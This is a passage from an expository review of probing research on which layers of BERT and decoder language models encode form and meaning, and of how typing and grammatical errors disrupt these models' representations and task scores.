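| DeBERTa V3 Large (24) | Encoder | 91.4 | 67.3 | 30.9 | 93.9 | 97.2 | 95.5 |
| GPT-2 Small (12) | Decoder | 84.0 | 67.1 | 53.0 | 93.9 | 97.1 | 90.9 |
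| Pythia 6.9B (32) | Decoder | 98.0 | 86.5 | 77.2 | 94.2 | 97.4 | 95.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (28) | Decoder | 91.6 | 76.9 | 78.1 | 91.5 | 96.6 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Decoder | 86.4 | 79.6 | 74.9 | 91.2 | 97.4 | 96.2 |

Word identity is easiest to recover from the lower layers and becomes harder higher up, while the score for inflection stays above 90% throughout. Li and Subramani say that these patterns hold across all their models, but the size of the decline in word identity varies a lot. The word identity score falls 35 points from bottom to top in BERT-base and fewer than 12 in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's score also rises slightly between the middle layers and those three-quarters of the way up.

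A small neural network recovered more word identity from the upper layers than the linear probe did, so some of the information remains there in a less direct form. But the neural network was often no better than the linear probe once the researchers corrected for memorisation. Selectivity, the lead over a control task with random labels, was low for word identity, at 9 to 13 points in BERT-base.

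Word identity fades in higher layers, which fits the 2019 findings that surface information is strongest in the lower layers. Jawahar and colleagues found that word content peaked at layer 4 rather than at the lowest layer, probably because they used the [CLS] vector.

The results for inflection fit this pattern less well. Tense and number were among the "semantic" tests of 2019, and their scores peaked at layers 6 to 9, but Li and Subramani's probes could already detect such features at layer 0. The 2019 tests were harder because a probe had to identify the main verb's tense from a single vector for the whole sentence, while Li and Subramani gave their probes the relevant word's vector. The 2019 peaks therefore probably reflect BERT finding the main verb or subject and passing its features to [CLS], and are weak evidence of where those features first appear.

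Inflection scores also vary somewhat across layers, but they start so high that the variation is easy to miss. In BERT-base the error rate falls from 6.6% at the bottom to 2.3% at layer 6, then rises to 4.9% at the top. Context probably accounts for the improvement, since a form like "walk" can be an infinitive or a present tense. Layer 6 is close to the layer Liu and colleagues found best for part-of-speech tagging.

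Li and Subramani also tested Chinese, French, German, Russian and Turkish, and found the same contrast. Accuracy on word identity fell from about 95% to 25% in Turkish, which builds words from long chains of endings, but only to between 60% and 80% in Russian. None of the models tested in these five languages was a BERT, so the results show that the contrast holds in other languages but add no evidence on how BERT behaves in them. The study did not probe sentence structure or sentence meaning, so it does not show whether syntax appears in earlier layers than semantics.

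### An Italian construction

Gorzoni, Pannitto and Masini (2026), in *'Layer su Layer'*, examined both the form and the meaning of Italian expressions that repeat a noun around a preposition, such as "porta a porta" ("door to door") and "gomito a gomito" ("elbow to elbow"). They probed an Italian BERT, mBERT, UmBERTo (an Italian version of RoBERTa) and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa.

The first task was to tell real examples from lookalikes such as "zero a zero", a nil–nil score. At each layer, a linear probe used the vector of the preposition, or of an "unknown word" token that the researchers had put in its place. The baseline was a probe that used FastText vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it appears. The BERT-family probes did well on this task but outperformed the baseline only in the middle to late layers.

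The second task was to choose between three meanings: succession ("one after another"), accumulation ("heaps of") and contact ("side by side"). A baseline given the noun's number (singular or plural) did very well, because accumulation requires a plural. The four models beat it only in their highest layers. Both multilingual models did worse than the Italian ones on meaning, though they were about as good at identifying the construction.

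Meaning thus became readable in later layers than form, as the layer ordering predicts. However, the meaning task also had a stronger baseline, which would take more layers to beat even if both kinds of information built up at the same rate. Gorzoni and colleagues also found that changing the lookalikes in the training data changed which mistakes the first probe made, and they caution that such results partly reflect the design of the task.

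Their last test is stronger because it used prepositions the probe had never seen. They trained the probe on expressions with "a" ("at, to") and "su" ("on") and tested it on 100 examples with "per" ("by") and "dopo" ("after"). With the preposition's own vector, the probe scored close to the baseline in the lowest layers and improved sharply between layers 4 and 8. With the unknown-word token, its score rose more steadily, to nearly 90% in the last layers. The lower layers seem to represent mainly which preposition is present, and the later ones what the whole phrase means. However, all 100 examples had the same right answer, succession, so a probe biased towards that answer would also have scored well.

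### What fine-tuning changes

Most people who use BERT first fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset), finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD), and dependency parsing.

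Edge probes gave similar scores before and after fine-tuning. Most scores fell by 0.5 to 2 points, and part of that is noise, since scores varied by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs. The largest changes were a gain of 4.4 points in labelling phrases after fine-tuning on parsing and a loss of 2.9 points in labelling semantic roles after fine-tuning on question answering.

To see which layers fine-tuning had changed, the researchers took the same 5,000 tokens in the original BERT and the fine-tuned model, computed the similarity of every pair of tokens at a given layer in each, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A score of 1 means that the tokens kept their arrangement relative to one another. After training on MNLI, the second-to-last layer still scored 0.84. After training on SQuAD, the model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged sharply. After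 training on parsing, it began to diverge at layer 4 or 5.

Merchant and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether these changes mattered. In one, they froze the lower layers and trained only the upper ones. MNLI accuracy held up until they froze the last two layers as well, and SQuAD scores dropped once three or fewer layers could change. In the other, they removed the upper layers. Three layers were enough for nearly full performance on MNLI, and five for SQuAD. Parsing performance fell more in both experiments.

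The MNLI result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the upper layers hold meaning, because deciding whether one sentence follows from another looks like a task about meaning. Merchant and colleagues think shallow processing is enough for most of the examples in that dataset. Parsing, supposedly handled by the middle layers, needed the deepest changes.

Fine-tuning also changed the model's vectors much less on Wikipedia sentences than on sentences from the task's own dataset. A layer profile from the original BERT therefore describes the lower layers of a fine-tuned model fairly well but the top layers poorly. The size of the mismatch at the top depends on the task and the text.

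### Decoders and layer numbers

Decoders need a different reading of "layer". The attention scores of an encoder cover every pair of tokens. A decoder computes the same scores but blocks those that point to the right:

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d if j ≤ i, and −∞ otherwise

Here q_i is token i's query, k_j is token j's key, and d is the key length, as before. The softmax turns −∞ into a weight of 0, so no information from a later token can reach an earlier one at any layer. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", BERT can use "playoffs" to work out that "toronto" is a team. In a decoder, "playoffs" can't affect the vector for "toronto", and only the vectors for "playoffs" and the tokens after it can combine information from both words.

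A decoder thus builds its analysis both up through the layers and from left to right through the sentence. *Derivational Probing* concentrates on BERT because its method tracks how a parse forms across layers when the whole sentence is present, and cannot follow a parse that grows word by word. A decoder's first token also cannot represent the whole sentence as [CLS] does, because it attends only to itself.

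To get one vector per sentence, researchers usually take the last token's vector or combine those of several tokens. Acevedo and colleagues did this for DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion parameters, by concatenating or averaging the vectors of the last few tokens. They built about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of word classes but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush", and paired sentences with their paraphrases. They measured how well the nearest neighbours of a sentence in one set matched those of its partner in the other, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

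With joined vectors, the pairs with matching word classes scored above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high from the middle of the network almost to the end. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* therefore supports one half of the ordering, that meaning takes several layers to emerge, but it found no middle layers where syntax peaks. The high early scores for syntax may be partly due to the test, since a sequence of word classes can largely be read from the words one at a time. Two smaller decoders, Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B, gave similar results.

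Few studies compare the two designs directly. Of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 59% tested only models that read in both directions, 28% tested only decoders, and the remaining 13% compared the two.

The same layer number can refer to very different depths in different models. Layer 6 is halfway up BERT-base, a quarter of the way up BERT-large and less than a fifth of the way up Llama 3.1 8B. Converting the number to a share of total depth sometimes helps. Part-of-speech tagging peaked near the middle of both BERT-base and BERT-large. But the expected layers in *Derivational Probing* had almost the same numbers in both models, so converting them would mislead. Results can also differ between models of equal depth. The German and English BERTs both have 12 layers, but a word's syntactic parent is easiest to find at layer 9 in one and layer 5 in the other.

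## How typing errors change the input and hurt performance

Nearly all the layer profiles described so far come from correctly spelled text. A typing error starts to cause problems before layer 1, because a mistyped word usually isn't in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Researchers have often measured the effect on complete tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and a single wrong letter can lower BERT's score by more than ten points.

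### One mistyped word

Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, examined how BERT-base's tokenizer handles a sentence from a review praising a film "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature". They replaced about 5% of the characters with those on neighbouring keys, which turned "nature" into "natuee".

WordPiece works from left to right and always takes the longest piece it can find. It looks for "natuee", fails, and drops letters from the end until "nat" matches. It then does the same with the remaining letters, "uee", and finds "ue" and "e". One common token has become three fragments. The same sentence contains three other errors:

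| Intended word | Tokens | Typed word | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| nature | nature | natuee | nat + ue + e |
| rather | rather | rathee | rat + hee |
| its | its | 8ts | 8 + ts |
| and | and | abd | abd |

Splitting a word isn't harmful in itself. The tokenizer also divides the correctly typed "communicates" into "communicate" and "s", and the two vectors together come close to the meaning of the whole word. Kumar and colleagues argue that no combination of "nat", "ue" and "e" comes close to the meaning of "nature". "Abd" is a non-word, but it remains one token because it is in the vocabulary.

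The errors also affect words that were typed correctly. The sentence grows from 13 tokens to 17, and "beautiful" moves from tenth place to twelfth. This changes its layer 0 vector, which depends on the token's position.

### Errors that make another word

Some typing errors produce a different real word, such as "form" for "from". Both words are common enough to have their own tokens, so the number of tokens stays the same and only one layer 0 vector changes. The mistake can be recognized only from the surrounding words, as in "a letter form my sister", and they don't affect the vector for "form" until attention begins at layer 1.

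BERT's training replaced a few tokens in the text with random vocabulary entries, which gave the model some preparation for this kind of error. But the training never deliberately replaced a word with the pieces of its misspelling, such as "nature" with "nat", "ue" and "e". Most of the experiments below change letters at random, which mainly creates non-words, whereas speech recognition errors are mostly real words.

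### Spreading or fading

BERT's design supports two opposite predictions about what happens above layer 0. One is that an error in one word persists and spreads through the sentence. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a wrong vector at the bottom stays in the sum all the way up. The vectors for "human" and [CLS] would also pick up something from "nat" through attention.

The opposite prediction is that the damage fades. BERT was trained mainly to fill in missing words, and few words fit after "something rather beautiful about human". If each layer uses that context to move the fragments' vectors closer to the one "nature" would have had, the difference between the correct and mistyped sentences shrinks with depth. Context should help less with a mistyped "terrible" in a review, since "terrific" would fit the same gap. Both predictions could hold at once if the mistyped word's vectors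 move closer to the correct one while the vectors of neighbouring words move further from theirs.

Typing errors could lower BERT's test scores without changing the order of the layers where the scores peak, or vice versa. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surface test peaks at layer 3 with a score of 95, a syntactic test at layer 7 with 84 and a semantic test at layer 9 with 79. If errors lower every score by 15 points at every layer, the peaks stay where they were, but much of the information has become unreadable. If errors instead lower the peak scores by only two points but move the syntactic peak to layer 10, most of the information is still readable, but the syntactic peak now comes after the semantic one. A statement that BERT's layers are "robust" could refer to either result.

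### The worst typo in the worst place

Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, tested an uncased BERT-base model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They chose where to put a typo using the gradient of the model's loss for each token, which measures how strongly a small change in that token's vector would affect the loss. They tried several typos on the chosen word and stopped as soon as one changed the model's answer. If none did, they added another typo, up to a set limit.

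| Maximum typos per sentence | Accuracy, most influential words | Accuracy, random words | Accuracy, least influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 86.1 | 91.7 |
| 2 | 62.3 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 87.2 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 39.3 | 83.9 |

A single typo in the most influential word lowered the score by more than 20 points (another table in the paper has 70.3 instead of 69.0), while ten typos in the least influential words lowered it by nine. In one sentence the typo turned "inspire" into "inspird", which the tokenizer split into "ins", "pi" and "rd". Hitting the wrong key did the most harm, and inserting an extra letter did the least. Sun and colleagues suggest that an insertion such as "applee" often leaves most of the original tokens in place.

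These are worst-case figures, although the paper describes its typos as natural. The procedure kept searching for errors that would flip the answer, which careless typists don't do. As a result, accuracy with ten typos in random words fell to 39.3%, well below the 50% that guessing would give.

Sun and colleagues also asked ten people to spot typos in 100 sentences, with three seconds per sentence. When sentences had up to five typos, the readers noticed errors in about 19 sentences if the typos were in the words that most influenced BERT, and in about 41 if they were in the least influential words, which are often very common ones. For example, readers noticed the typo in "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", but it did not change the model's answer.

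Typos hurt question answering more than sentiment analysis. One typo in a question lowered the F1 score from 88.2 to 60.5 when it was in a random word, and to 45.9 when it was in the most influential word.

### Random errors at rising rates

To measure the average case, Kumar and colleagues replaced a fixed share of a dataset's characters, chosen at random, with characters from neighbouring keys. They did this before splitting the dataset into training and test data, so BERT-base was fine-tuned as well as tested on text with errors. The two sentiment columns below show F1 scores on film reviews. The last column shows the correlation between the model's and people's ratings of how similar two sentences are.

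| Characters replaced | Five-letter words hit (estimate) | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2.5% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 15% | 56% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 22.5% | 72% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The second column is calculated rather than measured. If each character has a 5% chance of being replaced, a five-letter word has a 0.95⁵, or 77%, chance of staying unchanged. A character error rate that looks modest therefore produces a high word error rate, and the lower rows describe text that few people would send.

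Fine-tuning on text with the same kind of errors did not prevent the losses. One likely reason is that random replacement rarely changes a word the same way twice, so the model has little chance to learn a particular misspelling.

### One error per text

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) fine-tuned BERT-large and three other models on clean text and added errors only to the test data. They used seven kinds of character change, including inserted, deleted and swapped letters, common misspellings and changes of case. They also changed whole words, for example by giving a verb the wrong number ("What do a barometer measure?").

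The table shows how many points the models lost. BERT-large's clean scores ranged from 82.5 for sentence similarity to 92.6 for entity recognition.

| Task | BERT-large, one character error | BERT-large, four character errors | BERT-large, wrong verb number | ELMo, one character error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question classification | 15.8 | 18.3 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Sentiment | 17.4 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 11.2 |
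| Entity recognition | 12.2 | 16.9 | 4.4 | 10.2 |
| Sentence similarity | 9.8 | 13.6 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| Question answering | 12.2 | 16.4 | 3.6 | 7.8 |

The first error caused most of the drop in performance, and three more added only 2.5 to 4.7 points to it. Wrong verb forms lowered performance much less than character errors did, possibly because they are ordinary tokens or because few of these tasks depend on whether a verb is singular.

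Of the seven character changes Moradi and Samwald tested, common misspellings did by far the most damage, lowering BERT-large's score on question classification from 90.4 to 58.4. They don't explain this result, which is surprising because the list of misspellings and most of BERT's training text both came from Wikipedia.

Twenty people read samples of the changed texts. For the changes that should preserve meaning, which included all the character errors, they judged 94% of the samples understandable and unchanged in meaning.

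### What is left of a word's meaning

Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, tested BERT on single words, without sentence context. They took adjectives from a list of positive and negative words and made misspelled forms of each, some with a typing error and some with letters repeated for emphasis, as on social media. They then sorted the pairs of original and misspelled words by how many of the original word's tokens remained.

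For each pair, they averaged the output vectors of the tokens in each spelling and computed the cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point in the same direction) between the two averages. As a baseline, they compared the correct words with the unrelated word "the".

| Damage to the tokens | Example | Share of typing errors | Similarity to the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word was one token, now lost | tasty → taaasty | 36% | 0.29 |
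| The word was several tokens, all lost | stun → stunn | 14% | 0.41 |
| Some tokens remain | effectiveness → efectiveness | 49% | 0.58 |
| All tokens remain, with extra ones | hilarious → hilariousss | almost none | 0.69 |
| Baseline: the word "the" | | | 0.69 |

Half the typing errors left none of the correct word's tokens in BERT's input. Even when some remained, BERT's vector for the misspelled word was on average less similar to the vector for the correct word than the vector for "the" was. RoBERTa did better when some tokens remained, with a similarity of 0.76 against a baseline of 0.72.

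Misspellings did less harm to a sentiment classifier. Of the words it had classified correctly in their normal spelling, it got 91% right when the misspelling kept all of the word's original tokens, 80% when it kept some, and between 56% and 65% when it kept none. Extra tokens in the middle of a word did more damage than extra tokens at the end.

Words that BERT stores as a single token, generally the common ones, lose the most. Typing errors therefore do a lot of harm in BERT's lowest layers. The experiment tested words in isolation, so it can't show how much of the loss a surrounding sentence would restore.

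### Is splitting to blame?

Kumar and colleagues attribute BERT's drop in performance to the tokenizer. They tried replacing WordPiece with a tokenizer that keeps words whole, so that a misspelled word becomes a single "unknown" token. With 10% of characters replaced, the correlation on sentence similarity was 0.65 with WordPiece and 0.41 with whole words. Whole words also did worse on clean text (0.69 against 0.89), since BERT had learned to work with WordPiece. Still, the results suggest that the fragments WordPiece makes from a misspelled word are more useful to BERT than an "unknown" token.

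ELMo, which builds its word vectors from characters, lost less performance than BERT on every task that Moradi and Samwald tested. But ELMo is also a different kind of network and scored lower on clean text, so the tokenizer may not be the only reason for its smaller loss.

More recent experiments better isolate the effect of how text is split into tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) split correctly spelled text into single characters and gave it to large language models. Models straight from pretraining could not continue the text sensibly, while versions further trained to follow instructions handled it. An unusual split can therefore make a model fail even when the spelling is correct.

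*LiteToken* (2026) removed rarely used fragments from the vocabulary, such as the "sembly" left when someone types "asssembly". Before the removal, errors that produced such fragments lowered the performance of the language models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B by 1.78% and 0.98%. Afterwards, the drops were 0.82% and 0.29%.

Typos can also disturb a model's internal state even when they don't change how words are split. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small GPT-2 model on typo-free children's stories, using single characters as tokens so that a typo could not change how a word was split. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden vector down into a limited number of active features. When every word contained a typo, the vectors at layer 6 of 8 activated nearly 30% more features than on clean text.

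Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that the kind of fragment matters. Errors typical of scanned text broke words into more fragments than typing errors did, but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on arithmetic problems only from 95% to 91%. Swapping neighbouring letters lowered it to 79%. They attribute the smaller drop to the scanning fragments following more familiar patterns. The test had only 100 problems, so the difference between 95% and 91% could be chance.

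### Current models

In a 2025 survey, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo conclude that every large language model tested so far performs worse on misspelled text, though GPT-4 lost much less than the others. They note that artificial errors tend to do somewhat more harm than natural ones, so most of the figures above may overstate the effect of real typing errors.

Newer models still lose accuracy, but the amounts differ between studies. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found small losses on French text, and *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found moderate losses in 12 languages. Only a third of the French test items contained typing errors. The rest had missing apostrophes or accents, which did less harm.

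| Study | Test | Words altered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Four reasoning tests | 10% | GPT-5.4: 90.8 to 81.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | The same, with extended reasoning | 10% | GPT-5.4: 90.5 to 75.8 |
| Suresh and colleagues | MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 5% | GPT-5-thinking-nano: 91.3 to 86.5 |
| Suresh and colleagues | MMLU | 5% | Llama 3.1 8B: 66.7 to 51.0 |
| Yu and colleagues | Seven French tasks | 5% (apostrophes) or 10% (accents, typos) | Six open models lost 0.6 to 1.8 points |
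| Zhao and colleagues | Five kinds of task | 10% | Open models lost 3.7% to 9.9% of their score |

Part of the difference comes from numbers, which Yu's team and Zhao's team left intact but Zhu's team did not. In Zhu's arithmetic problems, swapped characters turned a right answer into a wrong one in 77% of cases when they affected a number and in 33% when they did not. A number with two digits swapped is still a valid number, so the problem has changed, and a model may solve the new problem correctly and still be marked wrong. This is the hardest kind of real-word error, because nothing in the sentence indicates the original number.

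Zhu and colleagues confirmed in a controlled test that where errors occur matters more than how many there are. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when they scrambled the part of a problem needed for the answer, but by only 2.5 points when they scrambled an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Sun's team had found a similar imbalance in BERT six years earlier.

A high score on clean text is a poor guide to robustness. Among the 41 open models in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), Qwen2-7B was the most accurate at identifying what a user wanted, but typos hurt it nearly nine times as much as they hurt Qwen2.5-7B. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that very different models get worse at nearly the same rate when words are missing, but at different rates when characters are changed. They attribute this to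 the tokenizer, because one wrong character disturbs the token sequence far more than a missing word does.

### Why task scores cannot locate the failure

A task score measures only the network's final output, so it cannot show where in the network a typo caused an error. Moradi and Samwald deliberately treated their models as black boxes, which made it easy to compare four different designs but left the individual layers unexamined. If a typo makes BERT misjudge a review, the lower layers may have failed to recognise the word, or the middle layers may have attached it to the wrong part of the sentence. The vectors may also have been nearly right, but the classifier on top, trained on clean text, could not handle the small difference.

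An unchanged score doesn't prove that the layers are undamaged either. BERT classified "ut's a charming and often affecting journey" correctly, but it could have done so from "charming" alone, even if it never recognised "ut" as "it". Every table of BERT results above is therefore compatible with both predictions, spreading and fading.

Researchers have to examine the layers themselves to locate a failure, as Yin and colleagues did in 2020 for grammatical errors, or alter the layers and observe the effect, as the BERTwich study did in 2023. Zhu's team measured the share of attention that tokens damaged by typos received at each layer of two decoder models. This share peaked in the middle layers and again near the top in Llama 3.1 8B, and it was highest in the later layers in Qwen3.5-9B, so the typos were still affecting the models' processing many layers after the input.

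That attention could hurt the models or help them cope with the errors. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the attention to unusual tokens, accuracy on arithmetic problems fell further, by as much as 31 points. They infer that the models were using the fragments to reconstruct part of the intended word.

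## Comparing layers on correct and erroneous sentences

To find the layers where an error does harm, researchers give BERT minimal pairs, each an erroneous sentence and its correction, and compare each layer's hidden vectors for the two. In studies of both English and Italian, classifiers distinguish the erroneous sentence from the correct one best using vectors from about layers 7 to 9 of a 12-layer BERT. It is much less certain whether higher layers repair the damage.

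### Simulated learner errors

In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) started with essays by students in Singapore in which annotators had marked and corrected the mistakes. They picked eight frequent types of error, listed the likely substitutions for each, and wrote a program that put such errors into correct sentences.

Random errors in up to 15% of a sentence's words reversed only 2% to 7% of BERT's correct answers across four tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. When a search procedure picked the most damaging errors, 25% to 34% were reversed, even though fewer words changed. Sun and colleagues had found the same contrast with typing errors.

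Wrong word choice and wrong subject-verb agreement changed the most answers. The word-choice result may partly reflect the method, because the program took its wrong words from a synonym database, replacing "compared" with "liken" and "week" with "workweek". Two of the researchers also judged 200 altered examples and kept the original answer for only about 88%, so some substitutions changed the meaning for people too.

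### Where a classifier detects each error

To see which layers register an error, Yin and colleagues froze BERT-base and trained a classifier on one layer at a time to judge whether a sentence was correct. Each type of error had its own set of 10,000 sentences, half of them with one or two errors. The classifier gives each token's hidden vector h_j a weight α_j and adds up the weighted vectors:

α_j = softmax(v · tanh(W h_j)), s = Σ_j α_j h_j

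The classifier judges the sentence from s alone. Training sets W and v, so the weights show which tokens were useful for classification. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, where guessing would score 50%.

| Error | Example | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | "he grow" | 70.3 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 93.3 | 7 |
| Preposition | "under the matter" for "on the matter" | 62.5 | 82.7 | 92.5 | 88.4 | 8 |
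| Verb form | "after he growing up" | 67.4 | 83.6 | 91.4 | 88.1 | 8 |
| Noun number | "a spokesmen" | 64.6 | 77.7 | 88.4 | 84.3 | 8 |
| Article or determiner | "the" for "a" | 60.8 | 80.7 | 88.3 | 85.6 | 8 |
| Word choice | "liken" for "compared" | 73.9 | 82.6 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 7 |
| Linking word | "sobbed as hugged" for "sobbed and hugged" | 69.5 | 79.6 | 85.5 | 82.6 | 8 |
| Word order | An adverb swapped with its neighbour | 48.2 | 72.4 | 73.8 | 68.1 | 8 |

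Each test set had only 1,000 sentences, so a difference of a point or two between neighbouring layers means little. But scores for all eight types peak at layer 7 or 8, as do most of the syntactic tests on correct text. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found in 2019 that their scores for marking learners' errors rose until layer 7 and then levelled off.

At layer 0, where no context has reached any token, the classifier scores well above chance on seven of the eight error types. It cannot be judging grammar there, and has more likely learned that rare words such as "liken" and "workweek" are a sign that the program altered the sentence. Word-order errors give no such clue because the words stay the same, and the classifier does no better than guessing on them at layer 0. Their score is also the lowest at every other layer. Some of these sentences may not contain an error at all, since swapping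 an adverb with its neighbour can turn "will probably" into "probably will".

RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but more training data, showed a different pattern across layers. Its first layer already scored between 68% and 88%, and its best scores came at layers 8 to 11. BERT's peak at layers 7 and 8 is therefore not a property of all 12-layer networks of this kind.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether the classifier could locate the errors, although its training data did not mark their positions. They counted a success if the wrong word was among the two tokens with the highest weights. For agreement errors, the success rate stayed between 54% and 72% from layer 0 to layer 9, then jumped to 92% at layer 10. The rate for wrong verb forms jumped from 77% to 93% at layer 7, and the rate for noun number errors jumped from 65% to 85% at layer 9. For article errors, the rate never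 exceeded 55%, perhaps because a missing article leaves no wrong word to find.

At layer 7 the classifier judged 95% of sentences correctly in the agreement test but gave the verb one of its two highest weights in only 61%. In many sentences, it therefore found the evidence in other tokens, possibly the subject. By layer 7, attention could have carried information about the mismatch from the verb to those tokens. The figure for locating errors shows which tokens one trained classifier relied on, and the same information may be present in several tokens.

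### What an error does to the words around it

An error in one word also changes what BERT predicts for its neighbours. Yin and colleagues took real minimal pairs from the student essays, masked the same correct word in both sentences, and compared the probabilities BERT gave it. In "the financial burden of this group", replacing "this" with "these" lowered the probability of "group" by 0.41 but that of "burden" by only 0.01. Probabilities fell most for the words after an article error and, in agreement errors, for the words just before the verb, where the subject usually stands.

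So the effect of an error spreads unevenly, and much of it follows grammatical links. This may not count as damage, because "groups" is a better guess than "group" after "these", and a model that ignored the determiner would be worse. The test also uses BERT's final predictions, so it doesn't show at which layer the neighbours changed.

### Unusual vectors without labelled errors

A classifier that learns from thousands of inserted errors may learn the habits of the program that inserted them. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, avoided this by training on correct text only. They ran 1,000 sentences from the British National Corpus, a collection of ordinary English, through a model and fitted a Gaussian distribution to the token vectors of each layer. This is a bell curve in 768 dimensions, with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ that describes the spread in every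 direction. The surprisal of a new vector y is its negative log probability:

G = −log p(y | μ, Σ) = ½ d² + constant, with d² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

Here d is the distance from the mean, relative to the usual spread. For example, if a single dimension has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 6 is three standard deviations from the mean, so d² is 9 and the surprisal is 4.5 higher than at the mean. A sentence's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. A layer gets a minimal pair right if the unacceptable sentence has the higher surprisal.

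On BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 minimal pairs, BERT performed best at layer 9, RoBERTa at layer 11, and XLNet, a model of similar size, at layer 6. Performance dropped sharply at the last layer in all three models.

Li and colleagues then compared three kinds of anomaly, using 12 sets of sentence pairs, most of them from psychology experiments. Some sentences had a wrong inflection, some broke a restriction on meaning (planes don't laugh), and some described an implausible event in faultless English. For each layer L they computed

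gap_L = mean(S_L(wrong) − S_L(right)) / standard deviation(S_L(wrong) − S_L(right))

where S_L is the surprisal of a sentence at layer L. In RoBERTa the gap opened at layers 3 and 4 for wrong inflections and at layer 9 or above for most violations of meaning. It never opened for implausible events. Few results fit the layer ordering so neatly.

BERT did not reproduce this result. In BERT and XLNet, only wrong inflections produced a gap, so neither model showed a semantic gap in the upper layers. The table compares the percentage of pairs each model got right with the Gaussian at its best layer and with the model's own predictions for the masked word.

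| Anomaly | Example | BERT, layer 9 | BERT, masked word | RoBERTa, layer 11 | RoBERTa, masked word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" | 95 | 96 | 97 | 96 |
| Inflection | "that grocery stores" | 97 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Meaning | "The pilot amazed the airplane" | 73 | 96 | 93 | 96 |
| Meaning | "The cats won't bake the food" | 68 | 96 | 84 | 100 |
| Meaning | A plane that "laughed on the runway" | 53 | 100 | 91 | 98 |
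| Plausibility | "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs" | 47 | 92 | 49 | 94 |

BERT always preferred "landed" to "laughed" when filling in the blank, yet its layer 9 vectors were no more unusual with "laughed" than with "landed". A layer can therefore help detect an anomaly without producing an unusual vector, so the lack of a gap in the middle layers is only weak evidence that they do not respond to meaning. This also weakens the RoBERTa result, which had an exception. Sentences such as "The pilot amazed the airplane" produced a gap in the early layers, as wrong inflections did. Li and colleagues suggest that the real division may not be between syntax and semantics. They cite research on brain responses, in which an early, simple split between the two did not hold up in later experiments.

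They also found that a token's surprisal in the lower layers of all three models depended mostly on how rare it was, and that this connection weakened towards the top. They did not test misspellings, but a misspelling that breaks into rare fragments would presumably have high surprisal in the lowest layers, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

### Grammaticality in larger models

The middle layers also do best in current decoder models, which differ in design from BERT. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied six decoders from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier on the vector of each sentence's last token, using 50,000 ordinary sentences and copies in which a program had inserted, deleted or shuffled a few words. They then tested the classifier on sentences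 that linguists had written or judged.

Real grammatical mistakes look little like scrambled sentences, but the classifier still separated acceptable from unacceptable English sentences better than the models' own probabilities did. Although it was trained only on English, it also worked in other languages. In Swedish, with Gemma 2 9B, it scored a random acceptable sentence above a random unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the model's probabilities and 50% for guessing.

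On pairs where both sentences were grammatical but one was implausible, the classifier did worse than the probabilities. Wang and colleagues infer that the models represent grammaticality partly separately from plausibility. This is reasonable, but it is not evidence about the layer ordering, because they trained no classifier for plausibility and so could not compare the two across layers.

### Real errors in Italian school essays

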